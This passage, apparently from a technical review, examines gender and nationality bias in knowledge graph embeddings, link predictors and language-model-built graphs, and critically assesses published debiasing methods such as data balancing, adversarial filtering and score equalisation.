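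Because the vector adds up occupations, it also depends on the size of the graph. If 40% of occupations are male-biased in two countries, but one has 1,000 occupations and the other 100, the male-biased count is 400 in one and 40 in the other. An algorithm that compares raw distances will separate these countries even though they have the same pattern of bias, while one that compares only proportions will not. The paper doesn't say which kind it used.

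The sizes published in *Diversity matters* allow a rough check because both studies started from Wikidata copies with 1.32 billion triples and 93 million entities, and they have 12 places in common. The table lists these places by number of occupations, with the gender cluster each model assigned.

| Place | Occupations | TransE | DistMult | CompGCN | GeKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,886 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
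| France | 1,272 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Germany | 1,183 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Britain | 1,153 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 746 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 683 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Russia | 676 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Brazil | 527 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| India | 430 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Argentina | 420 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| South Africa | 290 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Arabia | 200 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

In each column, a single cut-off in the number of occupations separates cluster 1 from the rest with at most one mistake. The same is true of all four sets of age clusters. This doesn't rule out a real North–South difference, because Wikidata has longer records for rich countries. The seven largest graphs here are for countries usually counted as the Global North (though Russia's place is debatable), and the five smallest are for countries in the Global South.

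Rich countries with fewer entries are therefore more useful for separating the effects of wealth and graph size. CompGCN puts New Zealand, South Korea and Israel in the same cluster as Egypt, India and Nigeria, and puts Brazil with the United States and Germany. These clusters fit graph size better than wealth, assuming that New Zealand and South Korea have fewer recorded occupations than Brazil. Argentina fits neither explanation well, since TransE and GeKC both group it with the richest countries.

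The similarity figures also suggest that the size of a country's graph affects which cluster it joins. The average cosine similarity between countries is only 0.35 in TransE's first "Global North" cluster, but 0.87 in its "Global South" cluster. Cosine ignores the length of a vector, so countries grouped by their proportions of biased occupations should have similarities close to 1. Das, Soni and colleagues support their interpretation with national statistics, such as an average income per person of $43,298 in CompGCN's northern cluster and $21,326 in its southern one. But sorting countries by the size of their Wikidata records would produce much the same contrast. A better test would be to cut the American graph down to the size of Nigeria's, repeat the analysis and see which cluster it joins.

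The paper also lists occupations whose bias reverses between the clusters. It reports that intellectual work is male-biased in the North and female-biased in the South, while physical work shows the opposite pattern, and it relates this to women's employment. The lists don't support such a clear division. For TransE, physician, businessperson and photographer are listed as reversing in both directions. Swimmer is female-biased in the North with TransE but male-biased there with CompGCN and GeKC.

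AuditLP compares men with women and young people with old people within each country, so none of these results measure bias against a nationality. Separate rates for each country could have shown whether the model recognises Nigerians' occupations less reliably than Germans', but the published rates are averages over all 21 places.

### Predictors that also read text

Embedding models learn only from triples, but newer predictors can also use descriptions of the entities, which might introduce stereotypes from ordinary language. To test this, Schwertmann and colleagues built a dataset of 3.1 million Wikidata facts about 1.27 million people. They trained three embedding models and two versions of SimKGC, a predictor based on BERT, an early language model. SimKGC uses one copy of BERT to turn the person's description and the relation into a vector, and a second copy to turn each possible answer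 into a vector. It scores each answer by the cosine between the two vectors.

The table's second column gives the share of all test facts, not just those about occupations, for which the correct tail ranked first. Recall is the average over nine occupation categories.

| Model | Correct tail ranked first | Recall, men | Recall, women | Women's recall divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 32% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
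| DistMult | 22% | 0.109 | 0.108 | 1.0 |
| RotatE | 23% | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| SimKGC, basic | 60% | 0.32 | 0.41 | 1.3 |
| SimKGC, with more kinds of false triples | 60% | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.4 |

Schwertmann and colleagues conclude that predictors that use a language model are more biased, because their gaps between men and women are larger. The largest gap in recall is 12 points for SimKGC and four for the embedding models. But the embedding models recognise fewer than one person in ten, so their gap couldn't reach 12 points. In relative terms, TransE and RotatE are at least as unequal as SimKGC, though they do worse on women and SimKGC does worse on men. The paper also overstates the difference in demographic parity. It gives 0.47 as the highest gap for an embedding model, but TransE's is 0.51, so SimKGC's gap is larger by 0.06 rather than 0.10.

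SimKGC has another advantage over TransE that has little to do with bias. Its descriptions are the opening sections of Wikipedia articles, which normally state what a person is known for. This text often contains the answer, or something close to it, while TransE has to infer the answer from other facts. SimKGC's close answers can still be marked wrong, because only the occupations in the test set count as correct. If the test answer is "novelist", for example, "writer" counts as an error.

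The most accurate version of SimKGC overestimated the share of women in seven of the nine occupation categories. For example, women were 40% of its predicted poets and 25% of the actual ones. These shares come from small groups, such as 28 poets, so they are weak evidence about any one occupation.

### Graph neural networks

Sasaki's October 2025 benchmark, the source of the YAGO and DBpedia nationality figures given earlier, also includes a graph made from Wikidata. It covers eight methods (a standard model and seven designed to be fairer), four network designs and three rules for when to stop training.

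For YAGO, the comparison is again between Westerners and non-Westerners. The Wikidata models distinguish politicians from everyone else, and the comparison is between men and women. The table gives results for one common network design, trained until validation accuracy peaked. Gaps are in percentage points, and the last row shows the result of giving everyone the more common label.

| Method | YAGO accuracy | YAGO parity gap | YAGO recall gap | Wikidata accuracy | Wikidata parity gap | Wikidata recall gap |
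|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.9% | 24.4 | 33.3 | 67.1% | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| FairGNN | 66.5% | 18.8 | 27.5 | 66.5% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| NIFTY | 71.3% | 23.1 | 32.0 | 67.8% | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| FairSIN | 71.1% | 22.1 | 32.7 | 73.0% | 21.1 | 13.7 |
| Undersampling | 69.5% | 23.6 | 32.5 | 72.2% | 19.5 | 11.6 |
| FairDrop | 61.6% | 12.5 | 17.2 | 66.7% | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Same answer for everyone | 51.9% | 0 | 0 | 66.8% | 0 | 0 |

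The YAGO results are among the clearest evidence of unequal predictions by nationality. Among people who worked in politics, government or academia, the standard model's recall differed by 33 points between Westerners and non-Westerners. FairDrop, which removes links that lead to biased predictions, roughly halved this gap but lowered accuracy by eight points.

The Wikidata results look much fairer only because several of the models had learned very little. About 67% of the labelled people are politicians, including 77% of the men and 21% of the women. Calling everyone a politician is therefore as accurate as the standard model and perfectly fair by both measures. The models that improved noticeably on that guess, FairSIN and undersampling, reproduced part of the difference between men and women and had gaps of around 20 points.

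Sasaki reports that accuracy and fairness conflict more consistently in these three graphs than in the social networks and artificial graphs such studies normally use. Some of that conflict comes from comparing models that predict something with models that don't. The stopping rule explained 47% of the variation in the parity gap, almost as much as the choice of method (49%). A fairness result from a single training setup is therefore weak evidence for a method.

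### From biased vectors to biased applications

Work on word embeddings suggests that bias in vectors may not predict harm in use. In their 2021 paper, *Intrinsic bias metrics do not correlate with application bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no correlation between the two. Intrinsic measures, such as projections and the update-based score, use the vectors, while extrinsic measures, such as the fairness comparisons by Schwertmann and colleagues, use the errors in a task.

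Researchers could easily repeat this test for graphs by computing the update-based score and the recall gap for each occupation from the same vectors, then checking whether the two correlate across occupations. Das and colleagues measured the score, and Das, Soni and colleagues measured the recall gap, but neither paper compares them. The test would need far more people per occupation than AuditLP has, because with so few, noise in the recall gaps would hide a real correlation.

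Kraft and Soulier (2024), in *Knowledge-Enhanced Language Models Are Not Bias-Proof*, came closer to an actual application. They used three tests of stereotyping to compare the language model RoBERTa with KEPLER and CoLAKE, two modified versions that also learn from Wikidata. SEAT applies the word association test to sentences. CrowS-Pairs counts how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a less stereotyped one. StereoSet asks a model to choose between stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and irrelevant words, and combines the result with a score for how well the model handles language.

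They also tested recall of facts by turning Wikidata triples into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___". The sentences covered ten relations, including occupation, citizenship and place of birth.

| Test | Ideal value | RoBERTa | KEPLER | CoLAKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT, gender | 0 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| SEAT, religion | 0 | 0.13 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 50 | 60.0 | 50.5 | 58.1 |
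| StereoSet, religion | 100 | 62.9 | 68.3 | 69.8 |
| StereoSet, profession | 100 | 67.4 | 66.1 | 66.5 |
| Correct facts about women | 100% | 12.7% | 13.1% | 13.8% |
| Correct facts about men | 100% | 19.4% | 18.8% | 21.0% |

Adding Wikidata neither removed the bias nor clearly increased it. The results for religion are contradictory. KEPLER is far more biased than RoBERTa on SEAT, but almost unbiased on CrowS-Pairs and moderately better on StereoSet. All three models were about two thirds as accurate for women as for men, with or without Wikidata. That gap may partly reflect differences in fame or in the facts tested.

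The experiment can't show whether the language models picked up bias from the graph, because RoBERTa was already biased and the graph was the same throughout. Separating the two sources of bias would require training KEPLER twice, once on Wikidata and once on a version with the gender or religion associations removed.

Kraft and Soulier also describe an earlier study by Melotte and colleagues, who trained language models on graphs of everyday knowledge. One small model trained on ConceptNet described Afghans and Indians more negatively than average, and bias increased with the size of the graph. This suggests a graph can affect how a language model describes nationalities. But ConceptNet contains general statements about groups, whereas Wikidata mostly contains facts about individuals.

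None of these studies tests a recommender system, though Sasaki and Das, Soni and colleagues both list recommendation among the uses of knowledge graphs. A useful test would have to compare the jobs or products a system shows to similar men and women, first with ordinary vectors and then with debiased ones.

### Language models as predictors and authors of graphs

Large language models can also predict someone's occupation without a graph embedding. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, a 2025 paper, gave models biographies under different first names and asked for the person's occupation, using over 3.5 million prompts per model. The models were more accurate when the gender suggested by the name matched the stereotype of the occupation. The models' internal vectors for the names indicated some of this bias in predictions, but not consistently.

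The task resembles link prediction, and changing only the name makes it a cleaner experiment than comparing real men and women. But a biography contains much more information than most Wikidata entries, so a name could have a larger effect for someone with only three recorded facts.

Language models can also generate whole knowledge graphs. The GPTKB project starts with one entity, asks a model for facts about it, then asks about each new entity in the answers. Gender balance differs greatly across three versions of the graph, which are described in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, and *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026).

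| Version | Language model | Entries marked female | Entries marked male | Female share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB | GPT-4o mini | 15,000 | 8,000 | 65% |
| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 196,000 | 168,000 | 54% |
| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 34,000 | 70,000 | 33% |

These shares cover only people with a stated gender, who were about 22% of the people in v1.5. The models may mention gender more often for women. In the first version, an estimate from first names put women at about 37%, compared with 65% in the table. The newest version isn't necessarily more biased than the others, since its builders changed the method as well as the model. It has about two men for every woman, which is still more balanced than Wikidata.

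Stereotypes for particular occupations persist even when the overall gender balance is better. In v1.5, women outnumber men among nurses by 39.5 to 1, compared with about 4.4 to 1 in Kronk's Wikidata counts. Among software engineers, there are 0.38 women for every man. In embeddings trained on this graph, an evenly split occupation would lean slightly male, because women are the majority of the other people with a stated gender.

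Nationality is more consistently skewed. Americans account for 31.5% of the nationalities in GPTKB v1.5 and Chinese people for about 1%. Hu and colleagues count about 86,000 entries for the United States in v2.0 and 1,000 for China. Using such a model to fill gaps in Wikidata could therefore add most to the countries that already have the longest records. Researchers can't tell from the GPTKB counts whether the model would also make more mistakes about people from other countries. To find out, they would need to hide known facts about people of different nationalities whose records are similar in length, and have the model predict them.

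## Adding and removing training facts

The link between gender and occupation starts with skewed counts in the training facts, so an obvious remedy is to change those facts before training. Researchers have deleted the facts that state people's gender, added real women or made-up people to the data, and removed the facts that contribute most to bias. All of these experiments changed some measure of bias, but none included a standard accuracy score such as MRR, so their effect on accuracy is unknown.

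### Deleting the sensitive facts

In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Fisher and colleagues removed all gender, religion, ethnicity and nationality relations from FB15K and retrained TransE. They then trained a probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, to predict each attribute from the resulting embeddings of people.

| Probe accuracy | Gender | Religion | Ethnicity | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
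| Always guessing the most common value | 76.7% | 29.2% | 14.2% | 59.4% |
| Sensitive facts deleted | 85.3% | 40.2% | 42.0% | 69.0% |
| All facts kept | 99.0% | 55.2% | 53.4% | 79.9% |
| Share of the lead over guessing that survived | 39% | 42% | 71% | 47% |

Deletion lowered the probe's accuracy, but it still did better than guessing for all four attributes. Deletion affected ethnicity least, possibly because FB15K stores many facts in both directions. Fisher and colleagues don't say whether they deleted both copies. If a relation from ethnic groups to their members stayed in the training data, the model could still have learned ethnicity directly.

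The experiment also doesn't show whether deleting gender facts made the model's profession predictions fairer, since information in a vector may have little effect on a particular prediction. Deletion makes fairness harder to check because training no longer gives "male" and "female" meaningful vectors, which researchers need to calculate a projection or an update-based score.

### Facts that act as substitutes

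A proxy is a fact that reveals an attribute without stating it. Training on (person, languages, French) moves the vectors of all French speakers in a similar direction. If most French speakers in the graph have French nationality, a probe can learn to predict that nationality from the shared direction.

Knowing people's professions also makes their gender easier to guess. Kronk found that women make up 11.2% of physicists and 81.4% of nurses in Wikidata. In a group of 1,000 physicists and 1,000 nurses with those shares, guessing "male" for everyone would be right 53.7% of the time, while guessing "male" for physicists and "female" for nurses would be right 85.1% of the time.

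Fisher and colleagues suggest languages and professions as likely substitutes but didn't investigate the cause thoroughly. Professions worry them more, because the vector of someone recorded as a nurse may come to resemble women's vectors, and the model can then use that resemblance to predict the person's other professions. They also list Wikidata relations they consider relevant to each attribute, including spouse for gender, place of burial for religion and mother for ethnicity. Deleting all of these would remove a lot of useful information, and other relevant relations would probably remain.

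Bias can also spread along chains of facts. Chuang, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Relational Bias on Knowledge Graphs*, tested a graph neural network in which each extra layer takes in information from one step further away. Networks with two or three layers predicted links better than a network with one, but scored much worse on fairness. The graph still contained gender facts, so this didn't test the effect of deleting them, but facts that stand in for gender could presumably spread bias in the same way.

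More recently, Hayder (2026), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, trained a model to infer users' gender from the films another model recommended to them. With five recommended films, it was right for 70% of users in a Yahoo Movies dataset, compared with 52% for five random films. Replacing four of the five recommendations with random films only lowered its accuracy to 61%. Hayder treats 50% as chance, but always guessing the more common gender would beat 50% if the users weren't evenly split. The recommender's graph also seems to have contained demographic facts, so its recommendations may partly reflect recorded gender rather than taste alone.

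### Adding real women

Radstok, Chekol and Schäfer (2021), in *Are knowledge graph embedding models biased*, argue that experts should make the data representative instead of relying on changes to the model. They tested this on Wikidata12k and DBpedia15k, small subsets of Wikidata and DBpedia. For the five most common occupations in each subset, they aimed for roughly equal numbers of men and women by adding women from the full graph.

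The researchers wanted the added women to be well connected in the graph. From the women with the right occupations, they picked those whose records used the most relations already in the subset, and then those whose facts pointed to entities already in it. In Wikidata12k, the number of women rose from 717 to 3,610, alongside 4,905 men. In DBpedia15k, it rose from 1,087 to 5,917, and the researchers also removed about 850 men.

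They trained TransE and DistMult on each version, then used the models to list the 100 people most likely to have each occupation. The table compares women's share of these lists with women's share of the people recorded in Wikidata12k as having that occupation.

| Occupation | Recorded, original | TransE | DistMult | Recorded, balanced | TransE | DistMult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician | 13.4% | 20% | 17% | 33.9% | 47% | 49% |
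| Writer | 24.8% | 25% | 28% | 34.7% | 75% | 61% |
| Actor | 57.1% | 62% | 50% | 56.7% | 67% | 63% |
| Football player | 0.9% | 2% | 1% | 49.5% | 92% | 50% |
| Physicist | 1.8% | 2% | 5% | 26.5% | 44% | 58% |

The "balanced" data are still uneven, since only 44 of the 166 physicists are women. Wikidata has many more women politicians than the 331 in the balanced set, so requiring women to be well connected in the graph probably caused some of the shortfall.

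Both models predicted more women after the change, which is unsurprising because training raises the scores of recorded facts, and many more of those facts now concerned women. But the predictions moved further from the data. Averaged over the five occupations, the difference between women's predicted and recorded shares grew from 2.6 to 24.6 percentage points for TransE and from 3.4 to 15.9 for DistMult. In DBpedia15k, the difference grew from 3.9 to 15.1 points for TransE and from 1.7 to 9.7 for DistMult.

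Radstok and colleagues think the larger number of people made the predictions more variable. Chance does matter more when an occupation is evenly split than when it is almost all male, but not enough to explain why 92% of the football players TransE picked were women. If TransE had picked 100 players at random from the balanced data, women's share would typically have been within about five points of 49.5%.

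The women's shorter records may be a better explanation. In the balanced Wikidata12k, women averaged 4.74 facts each and men 5.41. TransE can fit the known facts very closely for people who have few of them, which would push the new women up the list. Predicting new facts about such people is harder. Shomer and Wang (2023), in *Toward Degree Bias in Embedding-Based Knowledge Graph Completion*, confirmed that models learn poor representations of entities with few links. They improved link prediction by generating extra triples, which might also improve predictions about the added women.

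Radstok and colleagues had first tried to avoid collecting new data by using SMOTE, a standard method that creates artificial examples by interpolating between real ones. They applied it to finished vectors, adding artificial people of each gender in each occupation until every group was as large as the group of male football players. The predictions remained unbalanced. They suspect that vectors interpolated between existing women only fill the area where the women already are. For example, if two women physicists are at −0.8 and −0.6 along the gender direction, every artificial one between them will be no closer to zero than −0.6.

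### Is the model or the data at fault?

Radstok and colleagues attribute the bias to the data. They tested whether the models predicted a share of women that differed consistently from the share in the data. If the difference appeared only with the original data, they would conclude that the model reflects its training data. If it persisted after balancing, either the model was biased or it had picked up a bias that their analysis missed.

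By that test, the results don't show that the models are unbiased, because the differences persisted and grew. The researchers note that women were mostly overrepresented in the predictions and conclude that the models are less biased than the data. But a list of football players that is 92% women is also skewed when the data are half women. Women were also underrepresented in some cases. In the balanced DBpedia15k, they were 57% of athletes but only 22% of DistMult's list.

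With the same balanced training data, TransE's list of football players was 92% women and DistMult's was 50%, so the data can't be the only cause of the bias. But the data do matter a great deal, since changing them without adjusting the model raised the share of women on TransE's list of physicists from 2% to 44%.

The paper's conclusion that balancing improves the models' overall predictions lacks support. Radstok and colleagues report only the gender mix of the lists, not how many of the people on them had the occupation. DistMult's list of physicists has 58 women, although the data used for comparison contain only 44. The additional women could be physicists whose profession the researchers had held back for testing, or mistakes.

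### Adding invented people

Du and colleagues instead added invented people to FB5M, each with only a gender and an occupation. For an occupation with more men than women, they added a number of women equal to half the difference, up to 10,000. For an occupation with more women, they would add men in the same way. There were 466 female nurses and 36 male nurses, for example, so the rule gives 215 invented men.

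The vector for an invented woman engineer has to fit both "female" and "engineer", so training draws those two closer together. Real women should then fit "engineer" better, even though their own records haven't changed.

The researchers retrained TransE and measured the prediction-error gap, the average error for women minus that for men.

| Occupation | Gap before (×10⁻²) | Gap after (×10⁻²) | Reduction |
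|---|---|---|---|
| Physicist | 2.16 | 0.22 | 90% |
| Architect | 7.30 | 4.32 | 41% |
| Actor | −7.67 | −6.53 | 15% |
| Nurse | −9.80 | −9.16 | 7% |

Du and colleagues take the small change for nurses as further evidence that the gender ratio isn't the only cause of the gap. The earlier simplified example supports them. If an occupation's vector settled at the average position of its holders, adding 215 men would reduce the nurses' gap by about 65%, far more than the change they observed.

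Some of the reductions may not reflect better predictions for real people. Du and colleagues don't say whether they included the invented people when they calculated the new gap. Invented people have only two facts each and should be easy to fit, so including them would lower their group's average error. For soldiers, with 3,110 men and 78 women, the rule would create 1,516 women, about 19 for every real one. The gap could then almost vanish even if predictions for the 78 real women stayed the same.

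The right number of people to add is also unclear. As the example of skewed counts showed, a 50–50 split isn't neutral when the rest of the graph is mostly male. Adding thousands of women to one occupation also shifts the graph's overall gender balance, which is the baseline for every other occupation in training. Du and colleagues report the gap only for the occupation they altered.

### Removing the most influential facts

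In their other trial, Du and colleagues used influence functions to choose which facts to delete. For each occupation, they removed between 500 and 5,000 of the most influential triples, retrained TransE and compared the result with that of removing the same number at random. Removing the influential triples sharply reduced the gap for occupations such as singer, artist and lawyer, while random removal barely changed it.

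Random removal is a weak baseline. FB5M has about 22 million triples, so even 5,000 random ones are only about 0.02% of the graph, and few of them would concern singers. Deleting random facts about singers would be a fairer comparison. Removing too much is also a risk. In the chart for screenwriters, the gap goes from about 0.004 to about −0.003, which suggests that the bias eventually changed direction.

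A smaller gap may not mean better predictions for women. When an occupation leans male, the deleted facts mostly concern men, so the model fits men less well. If the average error were 0.5 for women and 0.4 for men, raising the men's error to 0.5 would close the gap without lowering the women's error. Du and colleagues don't report the two averages separately. They also don't report link prediction accuracy after either trial, so the effect on the rest of the graph is unknown.

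Kraft and Usbeck describe a study that tried three remedies for gender bias in OpenNRE, the program that extracts relations from sentences. Removing examples until men and women were equally represented reduced bias without lowering performance. The other two remedies, one of which was adding artificial examples of women, did not. Removing data has given less consistent results on knowledge graphs. In Sasaki's benchmark, it often improved fairness, but undersampling widened the gender gap for Wikidata. BIND, which finds and removes the people in the graph who contribute most to biased predictions, didn't finish within 24 hours on any of the three knowledge graphs.

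### When there is nobody to add

Adding real people keeps the graph accurate, but it only works if people from the underrepresented group exist and have entries. Fisher and colleagues point out that balancing US presidents would mean inventing women or deleting men, which would distort the training data or destroy much of it. (Kraft and Usbeck attribute a similar point to Radstok and colleagues, whose paper doesn't make it.) Less extreme shortages are common. DBpedia15k had no women among its 225 sports managers, and Radstok and colleagues ended up with only 31 women.

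A team could keep invented people out of the published database by adding them only to a training copy and discarding their vectors afterwards. The vectors of real people and occupations would still reflect the false counts. That might be acceptable in a program that recommends jobs, but the vectors would be a poor basis for estimating how many soldiers in the historical record were women.

Religion and ethnicity would be harder to balance than gender, and these experiments didn't cover either. Radstok and colleagues examined about 9 million people in a March 2021 copy of Wikidata and found that over 97% had no recorded religion. At that rate, about 200 of the roughly 6,900 bankers in the Wikidata extract that Fisher and colleagues studied in 2019 would have a recorded religion. With the rest unknown, a team trying to balance Catholics and Muslims among the bankers couldn't tell which group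 had too few members.

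## Training embeddings to hide sensitive attributes

Deleting the facts that state someone's gender leaves other facts that reveal it, and balancing the data requires enough people of each gender in each profession, who may not exist. Several teams have instead kept the data and changed the training so that a person's vector no longer reveals the attribute. Most judged success by how well a probe could still recover the attribute, which doesn't show whether predictions about professions became less stereotyped.

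### Two models with opposite goals

Adversarial training uses one model to produce the vectors and another, called the discriminator, to predict a sensitive attribute such as gender from them. Researchers alternate between adjusting the discriminator to predict gender more accurately and adjusting the vectors so that they still predict facts well but make the discriminator less accurate. Afterwards, they train a new classifier, called a probe, on the finished vectors, because it may be able to predict gender even when the discriminator can't.

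In *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, Bose and Hamilton (2019) imagine a user who presses a button labeled "Please ignore my gender when recommending movies" and expects recommendations that do not depend on gender. Enforcing this separately for millions of possible recommendations is impractical. But each score depends on the user only through the user's vector, so if that vector is statistically independent of gender, every score is too, and the predictions satisfy demographic parity.

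Making embeddings completely independent of a sensitive attribute also removes some information about anything correlated with it. In the earlier example of 1,000 physicists and 1,000 nurses, knowing someone's profession was enough to guess their gender correctly 85% of the time. Vectors that distinguish the two professions perfectly must allow at least the same accuracy, so hiding gender completely would make the model worse at telling physicists from nurses. If a method appears to hide an attribute with almost no loss in the model's accuracy, the probe may not have been sensitive enough.

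### One filter for each attribute

Bose and Hamilton wanted users to be able to choose which attributes to hide. Their training works as follows.

1. Each attribute has a filter, a small neural network that turns a person's vector into another of the same length.
2. At each step, the program chooses at random which attributes to hide, including each one with a probability of 0.5.
3. It passes the person's vector through the chosen filters and averages the outputs.
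4. It uses the average to predict facts, while a discriminator for each chosen attribute predicts that attribute from the same average.
5. It adjusts the vectors and filters to reduce the prediction loss plus λ times the log of the probability that each discriminator gives to the true value. It then adjusts the discriminators to increase that probability, with five such updates for each update of the main model.

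The weight λ controls how much accuracy the model loses in order to hide sensitive attributes. Bose and Hamilton show that all the sensitive information would disappear if the networks were powerful enough and λ grew without limit, but a model that gave everyone the same vector would also achieve this. Bose and Hamilton mostly set λ to 1,000.

The paper's main test used MovieLens-1M, a dataset of film ratings from 6,040 people, and hid gender, age and occupation. It measured the gender probe by its AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random member of one group higher than a random member of the other. With all three attributes hidden, the AUC fell from 0.712 to 0.511, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The typical error in predicted ratings rose 17%, from 0.865 to 1.01, although the paper describes the increase as roughly 10%. The gap between the average ratings predicted for men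 and women also shrank sharply, which is rare direct evidence that the predictions changed along with the vectors.

Training a model to hide only age lowered the AUC for gender to 0.541, nearly as far as training one to hide gender did (0.532). Bose and Hamilton attribute such effects to correlations between the attributes. The training may also have removed a lot of information indiscriminately, which would be consistent with the larger rating errors.

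The experiment on FB15k-237 provides little evidence about social bias because its "sensitive" attributes were three common entity labels, such as award nominee. The AUC fell from between 0.97 and 0.99 to between 0.77 and 0.81, while the average rank of the correct answer worsened from 285 to 542. This large loss isn't surprising, since such labels are useful for predicting facts.

### Why averaging lets attributes back in

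Fisher and colleagues argued in 2020 that each filter removes one attribute and leaves the others, so averaging the filters' outputs brings every attribute back. For example, suppose a person's embedding is (0.8, 0.6), where the first number encodes gender and the second religion. The gender filter returns (0, 0.6) and the religion filter returns (0.8, 0), so their average is (0.4, 0.3). Both attributes remain at half strength, and a probe could rescale them. With four attributes and four such filters, each attribute would keep three quarters of its strength.

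Bose and Hamilton's discriminators take the average as input, so their training should penalise this leak. In this simple linear case, however, the only solution is for each filter to remove every attribute. The gender filter is sometimes used alone, so its output can't contain gender information. Its average with the religion filter's output can't contain any either, so the religion filter must remove gender too. A user who asked to hide only religion would then also lose gender information, which defeats the purpose of separate filters.

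Fisher and colleagues tested the filters on FB15K with TransE. The table shows the accuracy of a probe trained on the resulting vectors.

| Vectors | Gender | Religion | Ethnicity | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common value | 76.7% | 29.2% | 14.2% | 59.4% |
| Untreated | 99.0% | 55.2% | 53.4% | 79.9% |
| Only the filter for that attribute | 93.3% | 40.6% | 39.1% | 73.2% |
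| All four filters, averaged | 93.4% | 42.3% | 47.2% | 73.6% |

Averaging made a clear difference only for ethnicity. It can't explain the result for gender, because the probe was still 93.3% accurate with the gender filter alone. The debiasing weight may matter more. Fisher and colleagues set it to 10 to keep the filtered model's accuracy close to their own model's, whereas Bose and Hamilton generally used 1,000.

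Hiding each attribute separately also doesn't hide combinations of attributes, a limitation that Bose and Hamilton acknowledge. In a graph with equal numbers of Catholic women, Catholic men, Muslim women and Muslim men, one embedding coordinate could be 1 for Catholic women and Muslim men, and −1 for Catholic men and Muslim women. This coordinate wouldn't help predict either gender or religion on its own, but a model could use it to treat Muslim women differently from Muslim men.

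### Filtering finished vectors

Bose and Hamilton's filters need the whole graph during training. In *Adversarial Learning for Debiasing Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2020), Arduini, Noci and colleagues designed a filter that needs only the finished vectors and people's recorded gender. They trained TransH and TransD on facts about Americans in DBpedia. Both models shift an entity's position for each relation, but in TransD the shift also depends on the entity. The raw data were so inconsistent that the team selected 11 relations and cleaned them by hand, leaving about 200,000 triples and 44 occupations.

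If F(h) is the filtered version of a person's vector h, training adjusts the filter to reduce

λ‖F(h) − h‖² + log(probability that the discriminator gives to the person's true gender)

The first term keeps the new vector close to the old one, and the second removes gender. The discriminator learns to increase the second term. The researchers first trained the filter to return its input unchanged and the discriminator to predict gender. They then trained the two against each other, with five discriminator updates for each filter update. Finally, they trained new classifiers to predict gender and occupation from the filtered vectors.

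The table gives the classifiers' accuracy. Each pair of figures comes from two versions of the embeddings, trained for different lengths of time.

| Model | λ | Gender before | Gender after | Occupation before | Occupation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransH | 0.5 | 67%, 67% | 50%, 52% | 49%, 49% | 48%, 49% |
| TransH | 0.05 | 67%, 67% | 44%, 54% | 49%, 49% | 49%, 48% |
| TransD | 0.5 | 68%, 68% | 50%, 51% | 49%, 49% | 44%, 43% |
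| TransD | 0.05 | 68%, 68% | 51%, 51% | 49%, 49% | 41%, 43% |

The filter made TransD five to eight points worse at predicting occupation, but didn't hurt TransH. Arduini and colleagues conclude that it removed gender without hurting the prediction of occupation, and Kraft and Usbeck repeat this in their survey without excepting TransD. An accuracy of 44% in predicting gender also doesn't mean that gender is better hidden than at 50%, since reversing every guess would give 56%. The 44% result suggests that these accuracies can vary by several points by chance.

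The team treats 50% as the result of random guessing, which is a fair benchmark only if the test includes equal numbers of men and women. The paper doesn't say whether it did. It also doesn't report link prediction accuracy for the filtered vectors, or whether the occupation classifier treated men and women more alike.

### Equalising a person's scores

Fisher and colleagues' 2020 method uses the model's own score function instead of a separate discriminator. It keeps triples such as (person, religion, Catholic) in the training data so the vectors for "religion" and "Catholic" remain informative. It also adds a second loss, which is smallest when a person scores equally for every religion.

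For each person in a batch of training data, the program calculates the scores for the 30 most common religions and converts them into probabilities with a softmax. It does the same for ethnicity and nationality, but uses only two values for gender. It compares the probabilities p with a target distribution G, which gives each value an equal share, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ Gₘ ln(Gₘ / pₘ)

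The sum runs over the values m, and the result is zero when the distributions match. The program averages this over people and attributes to get the KL loss, then trains the model to reduce

total loss = ordinary prediction loss + w × KL loss

The weight w can differ between attributes. The KL loss changes only people's vectors. The vectors for the relations and the religions stay fixed while the program reduces the KL loss, but they still change when it reduces the ordinary loss.

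Here is an example with three religions, for someone recorded as Catholic.

| Stage | Catholic: score (probability) | Muslim: score (probability) | Jewish: score (probability) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 2.0 (0.665) | 1.0 (0.245) | 0.0 (0.090) | 0.309 |
| Partly equalised | 1.2 (0.402) | 1.0 (0.329) | 0.8 (0.269) | 0.013 |
| Fully equalised | 1.0 (0.333) | 1.0 (0.333) | 1.0 (0.333) | 0 |

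The gradient for each score is its probability minus one third. In the first row, the gradients are 0.33 for Catholic, −0.09 for Muslim and −0.24 for Jewish. In the dot-product form of TransE, a step against the gradient therefore subtracts some of the "Catholic" vector from the person's vector and adds smaller amounts of "Muslim" and "Jewish". Ordinary training on the fact that the person is Catholic moves the vector back. The weight w determines which effect is stronger.

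Fisher and colleagues chose the weights by training a series of models on FB15K and testing each with a probe. Gender involves equalising two scores, which is easier than equalising 30, so a weight of 1 was enough. They used 100 for religion, ethnicity and nationality.

### Adding attributes back

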